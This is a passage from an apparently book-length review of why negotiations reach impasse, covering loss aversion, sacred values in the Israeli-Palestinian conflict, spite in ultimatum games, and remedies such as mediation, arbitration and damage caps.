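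The study is weaker evidence against fixed-pie perception than it first appears. The imaginary polls hardly changed what people believed. Those told to imagine Palestinian support rated it 3.5 on a seven-point scale, against 3.0 for those told to imagine opposition. With about 140 people in each group, the data are also compatible with Palestinian support lowering the Israeli vote by 15 points, a larger effect than the FARC's endorsement had in Colombia. Delegations from both sides had written the plan, so the study provides little evidence about how people react to an offer that comes from the opponent alone.

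*Revealing the zone of possible agreement between parties in conflict* used representative samples of Israelis and Palestinians to estimate how each population valued 256 possible deals. On average, both preferred 55 of them to the status quo. The most popular deals included freedom of movement, access to holy sites for everyone, prisoner releases and recognition of Israel as the nation state of the Jewish people. Leaders or armed groups may reject what the average person would accept. But the result shows that a settlement range can exist even when both sides might say that one can gain only at the other's expense.

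The order in which negotiators settle issues can also create a fixed pie, where one side's gain is the other's loss. Bland and Ross (2008) warn in *Relational Barriers* that if the parties leave their hardest issue until last, the side that gives way on it can no longer receive concessions elsewhere in return. Postponing a dispute may still help if the early agreements make it less important.

### Concessions feel like losses

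People tend to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain. This tendency, called loss aversion, affected how litigants viewed settlements in the earlier section on lawsuits. Most compromises require each side to give something up, and each may count what it gives up as a loss and what it receives as a gain.

Suppose a work rule is worth $1,000 a year to each union member, and removing it would be worth $2,500 a year per worker to the firm. Any raise between those amounts would leave both sides better off. But if both feel losses twice as strongly as gains, the union will want at least $2,000 to give up the rule, and the firm will pay no more than $1,250. No raise is then acceptable to both, even if they know exactly what the trade is worth and don't care who proposed it. Loss aversion can therefore cause an impasse by itself, but only when the gains from the trade are fairly small. If removing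 the rule were worth $5,000 to the firm, it would pay up to $2,500, and a deal would be possible.

The example probably exaggerates the effect for an ordinary wage contract. Nathan Novemsky and Daniel Kahneman argued in 2005 that people do not feel money they intended to spend as a loss, so a firm that budgets for raises may not see them as losses. Loss aversion should matter more when a concession takes away something a party never meant to trade. Bland and Ross, drawing on their work with Israelis and Palestinians and in Northern Ireland, describe how each party to a ceasefire can believe it made the larger concession. The stronger side thinks it gave up the chance to dictate terms, and the weaker side thinks it accepted a humiliation. These practitioners' observations do not show how often loss aversion, rather than a real imbalance in the terms, keeps a conflict going.

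## When do money and compromise fail to settle a dispute?

Loss aversion makes people demand more in return for a concession, but a large enough payment can still persuade them to make it. Some people insist that no payment would be enough, because they would be giving up a sacred value. *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000) defines a sacred value as one that a moral community treats as infinitely important, and therefore as wrong even to compare with ordinary goods. Such values need not be religious, and the paper's examples include racial equality and individual freedom.

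### A sacred value, a high price or a bluff?

Suppose a mining company offers a family $200,000 for its burial ground, and the family replies that the land isn't for sale. The family may have a high reservation value and would accept $2 million. It may be bluffing, and would take $250,000 if it believed that this was the company's last offer. Or the land may be sacred to the family, and then $2 million won't help and may cause offence. The reply is the same in all three cases, so the company can tell them apart only by seeing how the family responds to a better offer.

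Sacred values also don't scale with quantity as prices do. Baron and Leshner (2000), in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, note that people who hold such a value for forests tend to say that destroying a small forest is as bad as destroying a large one. Someone with a high price would charge more for the large one. An offer close to someone's price is also hard to decide on, while an offer for something sacred should be easy to refuse, even if it is upsetting. Hanselmann and Tanner, in *Taboos and conflicts in decision making*, found in two experiments that the difficulty of a choice doesn't always match the distress it causes.

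If one side treats something as sacred, the settlement range includes no sum of money for it, but may still include other deals. For example, a family that refuses to sell a burial ground to a company might exchange it for an older one that the company owns.

### Why considering an offer can be an offence

Tetlock and colleagues studied what they called taboo trade-offs, in which someone weighs a sacred value against money. They told 228 people about Robert, a hospital director who could spend $1 million on a liver transplant for five-year-old Johnny or on equipment and salaries. Some read that Robert decided quickly, others that he did so only after much thought. The table shows the readers' average outrage on a scale from 1 to 7.

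| Robert's choice | Decided quickly | Decided after long thought |
|---|---|---|
| Saved Johnny | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Spent the money on the hospital | 5.1 | 5.7 |

Readers judged Robert more harshly for thinking about it, even if he saved the boy. In another version he had one liver and two dying boys, a tragic trade-off with a sacred value on each side. Readers of this version were less outraged if he took his time (3.2) than if he decided quickly (4.4).

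A negotiator normally has to study an offer before refusing it, but a leader who spends a week examining a price for holy land may lose supporters even after turning it down. Tetlock and colleagues argue that putting a price on one's children, friends or country disqualifies a person from being a good parent, friend or citizen in the eyes of others. If they are right, anyone who offers money for such things is asking the other side to give up that standing, and money can't easily make up for the loss.

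Different groups treat different things as taboo. Among student political activists, the idea of buying and selling votes, organs or adoption rights outraged conservatives, liberals and socialists but hardly bothered libertarians. Only 12 of the students were libertarians, but the difference was large.

### Peace deals with and without money

Students reading about an imaginary hospital may give up a principle more easily than people whose homes are at stake. Ginges, Atran and colleagues therefore ran experiments within surveys of 601 Jewish settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students in the West Bank and Gaza (*Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, 2007). Half of the Palestinian students supported Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad, two armed Islamist movements.

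All the participants opposed compromise on the issues in question. Ginges and colleagues counted those who ruled it out however great the benefit to their people as holding a sacred value. By this measure, 46% of the settlers held a sacred value about giving up land, 54% of the students held one about both Jerusalem and the refugees' right to return to their former homes in Israel, and more than 80% of the refugees held one about the right of return.

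In each experiment, a third of the participants, chosen at random, judged a basic deal that involved a painful compromise. Another third judged the same deal with a material benefit added, and the rest judged it with a symbolic concession by the other side instead. Every deal would have created two states.

| Group | Basic deal | Added benefit | Symbolic concession |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Palestinians recognise the Jewish people's sacred right to Israel | Israel pays Palestine $1 billion a year for 10 years | Israel recognises the Palestinians' right to a state and apologises for wrongs done to them |
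| Students | Palestinians give up sovereignty over East Jerusalem | Israel pays each Palestinian family $1,000 a year for 10 years | Israel declares that it gives up its sacred right to the West Bank |
| Settlers | Israel gives up 99% of the West Bank | The US pays Israel $1 billion a year for 100 years | Palestinians give up the right of return |
| Settlers | Israel recognises the right of return as legitimate but admits no refugees | Israelis live in peace, free of war and terrorism | Palestinians recognise the Jewish people's right to the Land of Israel |
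| Refugees | Palestinians give up the right of return | The US and the EU pay Palestine $1 billion a year for 100 years | Israel gives up its sacred right to the West Bank |
| Refugees | Palestinians recognise the Jewish people's right to Israel, and refugees settle only in Palestine | Palestinians live in peace, free of Israeli violence | Israel symbolically recognises the right of return |

The added benefit reduced anger and support for violent opposition among students and settlers who had only a strong preference, as a bargaining theorist would expect. It increased both among students, settlers and refugees with a sacred value.

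Reactive devaluation can't fully explain this, because the money offered to the settlers would have come from the United States, an ally. The suspicion that a deal needing such a large sweetener must be a bad one can't fully explain it either, unless only people with sacred values were suspicious.

Symbolic concessions had the opposite effect on people with sacred values. They roughly halved the odds that a student would express intense anger and disgust, and the odds that a refugee would report joy on hearing of a suicide attack. They cut the odds of intense support for violence among settlers by three-quarters. If 20% of settlers would otherwise have shown such support, the concessions would reduce that to about 6%.

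Ginges and colleagues designed these concessions to have no practical value. For example, the settlers' first deal would not have required Israel to take in refugees anyway, so a Palestinian renunciation of the right of return would have changed little in practice. The concessions could still have reassured people that the peace would hold, but they didn't seem to make anyone more confident that the deal would succeed. People seem to have cared that the other side was also giving up something sacred.

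The evidence is less complete for symbolic concessions than for money. The average fall in settlers' support for violence was of borderline significance, and for students, Ginges and colleagues report only a fall in anger. Someone who is less angry about a deal may still vote against it, so the study doesn't show that an apology would bring about a settlement.

### Do sacred values bend?

The deals were hypothetical, so nobody turned down real money. People can tell an interviewer that a payment is an insult without giving anything up, and a loyal member of a community might feel obliged to say so. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge more generally, in a footnote, that people's actual choices may contradict what they proclaim.

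Some refusals are real and persist at great cost. In 2006 the new Hamas government lost foreign funding and could not pay its employees, but still refused to recognise Israel's right to exist. Isaac Ben Israel, a former Israeli air force general quoted by Ginges and colleagues, took this as proof that the refusal was part of Hamas's core values. Like Ben Israel, Hamas spokesman Ghazi Hamad wanted a statement from the other side before he would discuss land. He said in the same month that Israel should first apologise for the Palestinians' "tragedy in 1948", and then the two sides could talk about the right of return.

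Other values give way quite easily. Baron and Leshner asked 50 students about 13 actions, such as cutting down an ancient forest or buying clothes made by child workers. On average, the students called 57% of them unacceptable no matter how great the benefits. When asked to think of a benefit that would justify each action, they could do so for 53% of those they had ruled out, but they withdrew only about 10% of their original refusals. In a later experiment, the share of values that people called absolute fell from 48% to 34% after they had looked for exceptions, and stayed the same for values they had not thought about.

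Absolute refusals also became less common when the harm was small or unlikely. People were more willing to accept genetically engineered wheat if the chance of harm was 1 in 100,000 than if it was 1 in 10. Baron and Leshner conclude that many such values are overgeneralisations, like agreeing that all apples are red without thinking of green ones. But most refusals did not change after the challenge, and the participants were mostly students with no personal stake in the answers.

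A negotiator's alternatives to agreement also matter. In *The Reality and Myth of Sacred Issues in Negotiations* (Tenbrunsel, Wade-Benzoni and colleagues, 2009), 212 business students negotiated in pairs as a lumber company and a Dakota tribe that regarded the company's forest as sacred. They negotiated how many of four groves the company would harvest, by what method, and how many educational facilities it would sponsor. A focus on the sacred issue led to more impasses and worse deals, but only when both sides believed they had a good alternative to agreement. When their alternatives were poor, it had no effect. Tenbrunsel and colleagues call such issues "pseudo-sacred" because negotiators trade them when they have to.

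That label may be too harsh. If the company will cut down all four groves without a deal, the tribe protects more sacred land by giving up one grove than by refusing to talk. People can compromise to save as much as possible of something they would never sell. The students were also playing a role and could trade away the forest without losing anything they themselves held sacred, so the experiment may be weak evidence of how a real tribe would bargain.

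### Anger and spite

People also refuse money when nothing sacred is involved. The ultimatum game from the previous section shows this because a responder who cared only about money would accept any offer rather than leave both players with nothing. Oosterbeek, Sloof and Van De Kuilen combined 75 results from 37 papers and found that proposers offered 40% of the sum on average, and responders rejected 16% of offers. Responders reject low offers much more often. *Coupling and Decoupling of Unfairness and Anger in Ultimatum Bargaining* (Srivastava, Espinoza and Fedorikhin, 2009) reports an experiment in which 57% of responders rejected $2 out of $10, and 19% rejected $4.

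Pillutla and Murnighan (1996), in *Unfairness, Anger, and Spite*, attributed such rejections to wounded pride. Someone sees a small offer as unfair, gets angry and rejects it out of spite, so neither side gets the money. In their experiment, people rejected offers most often when they could tell that the offer was unfair and that the proposer was responsible for it. Anger predicted rejections better than the belief that the offer was unfair did.

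Srivastava and colleagues point out two weaknesses in that study. It inferred anger and perceived unfairness from open-ended comments, and it collected them before people decided, so describing their anger may have made them more likely to reject. Their own pilot study used rating scales after the decision, and anger again explained rejections better than perceived unfairness did. But people who have just turned down $2 may exaggerate their anger to justify it. Two further studies avoided this problem by giving some responders an unrelated event to blame for their anger. These responders judged the offers to be just as unfair, but rejected them less often. Giving people something to blame for sadness made no difference. These results are good evidence that anger itself leads to some rejections.

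But anger alone is probably not enough to make people reject an unfair offer. Buskens, Kovacic and colleagues (2023), in *Social preferences trump emotions in human responses to unfair offers*, compared the ultimatum game with an "impunity game", in which a responder who rejects an offer loses their own share but the proposer keeps theirs. Proposers could offer half or a fifth, and did not know which game they were in. Responders rejected the unfair offer 33.3% of the time in the ultimatum game and only 6.5% in the impunity game, although they reported more anger in the impunity game. How much they frowned did not predict rejections either.

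In *The private rejection of unfair offers and emotional commitment*, Toshio Yamagishi and colleagues had found a much smaller difference. Between 30% and 40% of responders rejected unfair offers even when only they would lose by it, compared with 60–70% in the standard game. Buskens and colleagues suspect that some of those responders doubted they were playing against real people, because the researchers had set many of the offers in advance. In Buskens and colleagues' own experiment, each person played 48 rounds and reported little anger, on average less than "moderately" even for the worst offers, so strong anger might still make people reject an offer when it hurts only themselves. Chowdhury, Rangaswamy and Kolte (2026), in *Characterizing Ultimatum Game responders*, review 31 studies and describe the same general pattern as Buskens and colleagues, with rejections least common in the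 impunity game. Most people who turn down money out of anger therefore seem to want the rejection to hurt the other side.

### Does spite survive large stakes?

Refusing a 20% offer costs $2 when the sum is $10 and $2,000 when it is $10,000. Yet for years, experiments found that raising the stakes had little effect on how often people rejected offers. The effect is hard to measure because proposers rarely make very low offers. *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games* describes an experiment designed to produce many low offers at much higher stakes, in which rejection rates approached zero as the sum grew. Oosterbeek and colleagues also found fewer rejections when there was more money to divide.

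Anger can still matter in disputes over large sums, because refusing an offer can cost little even when the stakes are large. In the first section's lawsuit over $100,000, suppose both sides put the plaintiff's chances at 50%. A trial is then worth $40,000 to the plaintiff after costs, so turning down an offer of $42,000 costs the plaintiff only $2,000 on average. It costs the defendant $18,000, because a trial will cost the defendant $60,000 on average. The defendant therefore loses nine times as much as the plaintiff, whereas when someone refuses $2 out of $10, the other person loses only four times as much. Refusing out of anger costs more in a strike, because workers lose their pay every week. But workers may also feel more strongly about the money, since Chowdhury and colleagues cite an experiment in which people rejected unequal offers more often if they had worked for the sum being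 divided.

In ordinary bargaining, showing sadness can look like weakness and invite exploitation. *Interpersonal effects of expressed anger and sorrow in morally charged negotiation* reports that when the issue is sacred, showing sadness can instead encourage the other side to cooperate.

### Leaders who can't be seen to concede

A negotiator may refuse a deal they would personally accept because of how it will look. De Dreu (2014) concludes that pressure from constituents often keeps negotiators from finding agreements that would benefit both sides. Negotiators sometimes create this pressure on purpose. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling described union officials who stir up their members before wage talks, so that the members will consider them incompetent if they settle for much less than $2 an hour. Management then knows that the officials can't accept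 $1.60 without risking their jobs, and may offer more.

Promising supporters a particular result works as a bargaining tactic if only one side does it. Suppose the workers would accept $1.70 and the firm would pay $1.90, but the union leader has promised members at least $2 and the chief executive has promised shareholders to pay no more than $1.60. Any wage between $1.70 and $1.90 would benefit workers and shareholders but embarrass both negotiators. If each would lose their job for breaking their promise, no wage is acceptable to both negotiators.

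Politicians have the same problem with voters. Hamas won the 2006 Palestinian election with 44% of the vote to 41% for its rival, Fatah, and an exit poll suggested that religious voters who strongly opposed the peace process were crucial to the result. A Hamas leader who was privately willing to recognise Israel would have had a good reason to refuse publicly, so the government's refusal under the boycott doesn't prove that its leaders held a sacred value. The interviews in *What Sustains Wars* have the same limitation. In 2009 the head of Palestinian Islamic Jihad told researchers that he would never accept the existence of Israel, but he would probably have said so whether or not he meant it.

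### Are some issues impossible to divide?

Even when there is only one child, one capital or one family house, people can often compromise by taking turns, compensating whoever goes without, or drawing lots. Two sisters who inherit a $400,000 house can agree that one will keep it and pay the other $200,000. The political scientist James Fearon argued in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that few issues between states are indivisible by nature, since governments can usually link them to other issues or add a payment. Princes once bought, sold and partitioned territory. Nationalism later made this much harder for their successors, so the indivisibility had a political cause.

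The lockout that cancelled the National Hockey League's 2004–05 season is an example from labour relations. The owners wanted a cap on each team's payroll, tied to the league's revenue. The players' union said it would never accept a cap. The lockout began in September 2004, and for five months the two sides argued mostly about whether to have a cap at all. In February 2005 the owners stopped insisting on the link to revenue and the union agreed to a cap. But the owners offered $42.5 million per team, the union wanted $49 million, and the league cancelled the season when they couldn't agree on an amount. That July the players accepted a cap of $39 million, tied to revenue, and a 24% cut in existing salaries.

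The cap was evidently divisible, since the dispute became one about its size once both sides had given up their positions of principle. It's less clear how much the principle had mattered. A cap would also reduce players' pay, so the union had a financial reason to resist it, and "never" may have been partly a bluff. But a leadership that has told its members for years that a cap is unacceptable will find it hard to start discussing figures early. By the time the union did, only days were left to save the season.

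### How common are these disputes?

Nobody seems to have measured what share of strikes or lawsuits involve a sacred value, spite or a leader who can't be seen to concede. The West Bank and Gaza percentages come from groups that Ginges and colleagues chose because they were central to a violent conflict. Ordinary litigants or union members are probably much more willing to trade.

Court and strike records provide only hints. In the federal cases that Eisenberg and Lanvers studied, suits in northern Georgia that accused officials of violating constitutional rights had the lowest settlement rate. Some people who sue over their rights may want a ruling more than money, but such suits may also be legally weaker. Strikes over a value that neither side would trade should rarely end quickly, but half of the strikes in Cramton and Tracy's data ended within 27 days. This suggests that such values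 cause few large strikes. Anger or fear of losing face could still have caused many of the short ones, since both can fade in a month.

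## What reduces impasse?

Anger often fades if the parties wait, but in a strike, waiting costs both sides money every day. Researchers have tested quicker remedies. Some correct a specific mistake, such as an overoptimistic forecast of a trial's outcome. Others bring in a neutral person or change what happens if the parties don't agree. Changing those consequences can backfire, because people have less reason to settle if failing to agree hurts them less.

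### Listing the weaknesses in one's own case

If a one-sided view of the evidence causes impasse, people who consider both sides of a case should settle more often. To test this, Babcock and colleagues gave the motorcycle accident case to 98 business students, who bargained in pairs for points towards their course grades. After reading the file, the students in 23 of the 49 pairs read a note explaining that disputants often overlook the weaknesses in their own case, so the judge's ruling surprises them. These students then listed the weaknesses in their own case. The other 26 pairs did neither.

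| | No list | List of own weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs that failed to settle | 35% | 4% |
| Average gap between the two predictions of the award | $21,783 | $4,676 |
| Average round of settlement (counting a failure as round 7) | 4.1 | 2.4 |
| Average legal fees per pair | $27,308 | $13,478 |

The pairs who made lists saved about $13,800 in fees, nearly half of the $30,560 that the judge awarded.

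The percentages come from nine failures among 26 pairs and one among 23. If listing had no effect, a difference this large would occur by chance only about once in 80 experiments. The effect was therefore probably real, but the true reduction in failures could be as small as 10 percentage points or as large as 50.

Landeo describes two other attempts with the same case that failed. In one, students read a paragraph about self-serving bias and took a short test to show that they understood it. Their predictions stayed as far apart as before, and they settled no more often. They expected their opponents to be biased but seemed to think they were immune themselves. In the other, students wrote an essay arguing their opponent's case. This did not change the settlement rate, and if anything it moved the predictions slightly further apart. My guess is that people who argue for the other side also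 think of replies to each argument, while people who list their own weaknesses do not.

The successful version also warned students that plaintiffs' figures were typically $20,000 higher than defendants', and that pairs who were far apart were more likely to go to court and pay legal fees, according to Stark and Milyavsky, who quote the original instructions. A warning alone had done nothing, so the list probably made the difference. But students on a negotiation course who read this warning may also have guessed that the experimenters hoped they would settle. Babcock and colleagues relied on the grades to make them bargain seriously anyway.

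The method takes little effort, and litigants don't have to show their lists to the opponent or the judge, so being honest does them no harm. Babcock and colleagues suggest that judges could ask litigants to write such lists at pretrial conferences, which American federal judges can already call to encourage settlement.

### Does it work on lawyers?

In most lawsuits, lawyers would make the lists. Stark and Milyavsky asked about half of their 468 law students to list the weaknesses in their client's case. This eliminated the $8,172 gap between the two sides' predictions of the award. Among students who made a list, the plaintiff's side predicted $3,065 less than the defendant's side, a gap not significantly different from zero. The gap in what the students considered a fair settlement hardly changed. It was $15,684 with a list and $16,351 without.

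If people refuse offers mainly because the offers seem unfair, a list of weaknesses may not help. The 1997 article reports settlements but not how listing affected judgments of fairness. Stark and Milyavsky's study reports the effect on judgments of fairness but not settlements, so their results can't quite be combined.

A similar exercise did not lower the forecasts of the practising lawyers whom Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues surveyed. The researchers thought that people with more invested in a real case might resist such exercises. The lawyers' cases were also approaching trial, whereas the students made their lists soon after reading the file. According to the Resolution Systems Institute, an American non-profit that studies court mediation, the researchers suggested trying early neutral evaluation, in which an experienced outsider assesses the case before the lawyers become attached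 to a figure. This resembles the outcome predictions that raised settlement rates in Mexico City's labour court, which are the best evidence that an outside estimate can influence real litigants.

Asking lawyers to be neutral seems to achieve little. In a classroom exercise reported in *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention* (Spamann, 2020), 391 law students argued an insider trading case in groups of three, with one speaking for the government, one speaking for the defendant, and one acting as a Supreme Court justice. Most had known their side for 40 minutes or less when they were asked to predict the outcome. More than half of those who had spoken for the government predicted that it would win, compared with fewer than 20% of those who had spoken for the defendant. The justices came in between.

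In two of the six classes, half of the students first saw a message reminding them that they had been advocates and asking for their opinion as a "neutral, sober observer". The message had no detectable effect. Because the argument was over, the students had nothing to gain from a favourable prediction, so the bias seems to have become part of how they saw the case.

Jeklic (2023), in *Can you trust your lawyer's call?*, had somewhat more success reducing bias among 166 legal advisers. Those advising the claimant expected an award 69% higher than those advising the defendant did. Jeklic warned advisers about the bias, asked them to consider the other side's perspective, or had them use "dialectical bootstrapping", in which people assume their first estimate was wrong, make a second and combine the two. These methods reduced the bias without eliminating it. Even a partial reduction can help,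 because the parties can settle without agreeing exactly on the likely award.

### What a mediator does

Accurate forecasts do not always lead to settlement. McCabe and Inglis (2007) ran laboratory lawsuits in *Using Neuroeconomics Experiments to Study Tort Reform*. In 46% of the cases that went to court, each side had refused an offer better than what it could expect from the court.

In the first section's lawsuit, if both sides put the plaintiff's chances at 50%, they would both prefer any settlement between $40,000 and $60,000 to a trial. But if the defendant offers $45,000 and the plaintiff demands $55,000, each may still hold out for its own figure. McCabe and Inglis suggest that players became more emotionally committed to their positions as they made concessions. Some may have expected the other side to give way at the end.

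A mediator is a neutral person who helps the parties negotiate but can't impose a settlement. Mediators often meet the two sides together and then separately, carrying proposals between them. In the private meetings, the plaintiff might admit that they would accept $50,000, and the defendant that they would pay it. The mediator can then propose $50,000 without either side having to give way first. The parties may also be less suspicious of a neutral person's proposal than of an opponent's.

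Mediators also test the parties' expectations, some by asking questions that lead each side to consider how it might lose, and others by giving their own view of the likely result. When a sacred value is at stake, a mediator could help arrange an exchange of symbolic concessions, which reduced anger and support for violence in the West Bank and Gaza surveys.

A mediator can't remove the problem of private information, though. If the plaintiff and defendant suspect that the mediator will propose a figure halfway between their private answers, each has a reason to exaggerate. Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem covers every voluntary, unsubsidised procedure, including mediation. But a trusted mediator may encourage the candour that people often show in the laboratory when they can communicate freely.

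### Does mediation work?

A high settlement rate among mediated cases is weak evidence that mediation works, because people who volunteer for it may already be more willing to settle. Suppose 30 of 100 pairs of litigants choose mediation and 24 of them settle, while 35 of the other 70 pairs settle without it. If 21 of the 30 pairs would have settled anyway, mediation produced only three extra deals, and comparing the settlement rates of 80% and 50% overstates its effect.

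A court can measure the effect of mediation by offering it to a random half of its cases and comparing everyone who received the offer with everyone who did not. For example, 59% of the cases offered mediation might settle, compared with 56% of the others. If only 30% of those offered mediation accepted it, the 3-point difference implies that mediation raised the settlement rate of the cases that used it by 10 points.

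Courts rarely run randomised studies. Sadka and colleagues cite a review by James Greiner and Andrea Matthews that found only 50 in the American legal system between 1963 and 2015, most of them on mediation and other alternatives to a trial.

In one of the best-known trials of mediation, in Charlottesville, Virginia, researchers randomly assigned separated parents to mediate or litigate their custody disputes. The parents who mediated reached agreement more often and sooner, according to the Resolution Systems Institute. Robert Emery and colleagues followed the families for 12 years and found that parents who didn't live with their children stayed more involved with them if they had mediated, without more conflict between the parents. Fathers who mediated also remained more satisfied than those who litigated, but mothers in the two groups differed little. The study was small, and mediation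 may help parents more than it helps strangers after a car accident, because parents have to go on dealing with each other.

Evidence from ordinary civil cases is mixed. A 2004 evaluation published by the Judicial Council of California examined early mediation programmes. In San Diego and Los Angeles, where the courts had assigned eligible cases at random, the trial rate was 24% to 30% lower among cases in the programme. If 8 in 100 cases would otherwise have gone to trial, about 6 in 100 did. But a case that avoids trial may be dismissed rather than settled, so there could be fewer extra settlements than trials avoided.

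A 1996 RAND study led by James Kakalik compared cases in six federal districts that had gone to mediation or neutral evaluation with similar cases that had not. It found no strong evidence that these programmes changed how long cases took, what they cost or how fair lawyers thought the process was. But more of the cases in the programmes ended with a payment, which suggests that mediation may produce additional settlements.

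Most lawsuits that survive the early stages settle eventually, so it matters whether mediation makes them settle sooner. If it moves a settlement from the fifteenth month to the fifth, the parties save ten months of legal work, although the settlement rate stays the same. But mediation wastes money if it only adds a meeting and the parties settle when they would have anyway.

The quality of an agreement is a separate question from whether the parties reach one. The Resolution Systems Institute describes a study of housing disputes in which landlords won possession more often in cases that had not gone to mediation, and judges attached fewer conditions when landlords won. Tenants whose cases were mediated were also less likely to face enforcement afterwards. Mediation may protect tenants, but tenants with stronger cases or more patient landlords may have been more likely to use it.

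Courts can offer mediation or order it. If it's optional, few people may take part, partly because proposing it can look like an admission of weakness. The leaflet about free conciliators in Mexico City had no effect. A court order removes the embarrassment of proposing mediation. Compulsion does not seem to make mediation useless, since judges in San Diego and Los Angeles could order parties to attend. But court orders also bring in people who don't intend to settle, and many litigants complain that compulsory procedures only add another expense on the way to trial.

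Newer randomised evidence is scarce. J-PAL's *The Impact of Court-Connected Mediation in the United States* lists a trial by Greiner in the federal court in Nevada, but gives no results.

### Two kinds of arbitration

An arbitrator, unlike a mediator, decides the dispute. If a town offers its police a 2% raise and their union demands 6%, an arbitrator can impose any raise under conventional arbitration but must choose 2% or 6% under final-offer arbitration.

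Many people worry that conventional arbitrators split the difference. If a union demands a 6% raise and the town offers 2%, the award would then be 4%. If the union lowered its demand to 5% before the hearing, the award would fall to 3.5%. A union that expects this has good reason not to concede, and so does the town. This is called the chilling effect, because the prospect of arbitration discourages concessions that could lead to a settlement. The effect should be weaker if arbitrators form their own view of a fair raise and pay little attention to the offers.

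In 1966 Carl Stevens proposed a remedy, which was to make the arbitrator choose one side's offer unchanged. An extreme offer is then likely to lose. Suppose the arbitrator thinks 3.5% would be fair. The town's 2% is closer than the union's 6%, so the town wins. If the union had asked for 4.5%, it would have won. Both sides therefore have a reason to be moderate, and once their offers are close together they may prefer to settle.

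But final offers need not come close together. Suppose both sides believe the arbitrator's idea of a fair raise is 4% on average, with a standard deviation of one percentage point. A bolder offer is worth more if it wins, but it wins less often. If neither side minds risk, these two effects balance when the union asks for about 5.25% and the town offers about 2.75%. Neither gains by moving closer, and each has an even chance of winning.

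This gamble is riskier than conventional arbitration in which the arbitrator ignores the offers. A conventional award would have a standard deviation of one point, whereas under the final-offer rule the raise is always 1.25 points above or below the average. People who dislike risk should therefore be more eager to settle under the final-offer rule. For mildly risk-averse parties, the settlement range would be more than 50% wider than under conventional arbitration.

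### Does arbitration discourage agreement?

Orley Ashenfelter, Janet Currie, Henry Farber and Matthew Spiegel (1992) compared arbitration rules in a laboratory experiment in which pairs of players bargained over a sum of money. They used the same distribution of "fair" awards for each type of arbitration, so the arbitrators were equally unpredictable. Pairs failed to agree at least as often under final-offer arbitration as under conventional arbitration, even though the risk in Stevens's remedy should have encouraged them to settle.

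Players settled much more often when there was no arbitrator and they lost the whole sum if they failed to agree. Arbitration of either kind made disputes more common because it made them less costly. Even an arbitrator who ignores the offers, instead of splitting the difference, protects the parties from the worst consequences of failing to agree.

In conventional arbitration, pairs settled more often when the arbitrator's award was less predictable. Ashenfelter and colleagues took this as tentative evidence that people were averse to risk. Dickinson, in *The Effects of Beliefs versus Risk Preferences on Bargaining Outcomes*, points out that pessimism could produce the same behaviour. For example, someone facing an even chance of $100 or $200 might accept a guaranteed $146 because they are averse to risk, or because they don't mind risk but expect to be unlucky.

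Dickinson therefore measured both risk aversion and optimism. Players first revealed their attitude to risk by choosing between safer and riskier lotteries. They then bargained with the same anonymous partner for 15 rounds, in some treatments without knowing what would happen if they failed to agree, and Dickinson recorded their expectations. The average player was risk-averse but optimistic. Optimistic players had significantly more disputes, while risk aversion had no significant effect on dispute rates.

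Dickinson concludes that making the result of an impasse more predictable is better than frightening people with an uncertain one, the opposite of what Stevens recommended. The 1992 results point the other way. One possible reason is that uncertainty makes a dispute riskier but also gives each side more room to believe that the arbitrator will agree with it. The second effect should be stronger in real disputes, where nobody knows the true odds and both sides have had months to convince themselves that they are right.

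Cheap arbitration can also attract disputes that would have settled. In the first section's lawsuit, a trial costs the two sides $20,000 in total, so they can settle unless their estimates of the plaintiff's chances differ by more than 20 percentage points. If an arbitration hearing costs them only $4,000 in total, a difference of more than 4 points is enough to prevent a settlement. If the plaintiff puts those chances at 60% and the defendant puts them at 50%, they would settle if the alternative were a trial, but would go to the hearing.

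Something like this seems to have happened when New Jersey required arbitration of car accident claims. Babcock and colleagues cite studies by Robert MacCoun and others, who concluded that most of the arbitrated cases would otherwise have settled rather than gone to trial. The programme had no appreciable effect on settlement rates or legal costs.

Arbitration may well lead to more impasses than the threat of a strike would, but it can still be a good idea because an impasse that ends in a hearing does far less damage than a strike. A police strike, for example, can endanger the public.

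### Hired experts

Another New Jersey programme used final-offer arbitration to set the pay of police officers and firefighters. Either side could hire an expert to help prepare and present its offer. In *Strategic Bargaining Behavior, Self-Serving Biases, and the Role of Expert Agents*, Ashenfelter and Dahl studied 18 years of the programme's records and found that parties without such help were less successful at constructing and presenting their offers.

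An experienced outside expert might help by telling a client that its offer is too extreme, which would correct a self-serving bias and perhaps lead to a settlement. Or the expert might be good at persuading arbitrators, whatever the facts. Ashenfelter and Dahl found signs that experts moderated their clients' bias in the early years. Later, nearly everyone hired one, mainly to influence the arbitrator.

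When both sides hire experts to argue their case, both may end up worse off. Suppose a union and a town each value winning at $100,000, and an expert costs $10,000. Without experts, each wins half the time. If only the union hires one, its chances rise to 70%, so it gains $20,000 on average for its $10,000. The town then has the same reason to hire an expert, which returns the chances to 50%. Each side has now spent $10,000 without improving its chances, but if either dropped its expert, its chances would fall to 30%.

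The New Jersey records show how real parties behaved over many years, but no one assigned the experts at random. A party with a strong case might have been more willing to pay for one, or a party in trouble might have needed one more. It's also hard to measure how much an expert reduced a client's bias, since the expert's private advice left no record.

### Capping damages

By 2007, 26 American states had some cap on what courts could award for pain and suffering. In the settlement condition, a cap reduces J, the amount at stake, so the parties can settle despite a larger disagreement about the plaintiff's chance of winning. In the first section's example, the plaintiff puts that chance at 0.8, the defendant puts it at 0.5, and they go to trial over $100,000. If a cap reduces the award to $50,000 and legal costs stay the same, the plaintiff will accept $30,000 and the defendant will pay up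 to $35,000, so they can settle.

Experiments have confirmed this only for caps that are low compared with the claim. Landeo describes two studies by Linda Babcock and Greg Pogarsky in which pairs negotiated over a pedestrian's injury from falling through a street vent. In the first, published in 1999, the plaintiff sought $1 million for pain and suffering, and some pairs learned that the law limited the award to $250,000. The cap narrowed the gap between the two sides' predictions, and more pairs settled.

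In the second study, published in 2001, the injuries were less serious and the judge's award was $325,000, far below a cap of $1 million. Adding the cap still moved the two sides' predictions further apart, led fewer pairs to settle, and made the settlements larger, even though a cap that high should have been irrelevant. Landeo attributes this to "motivated anchoring", in which people adjust their expectations towards a prominent number in a way that favours their own side.

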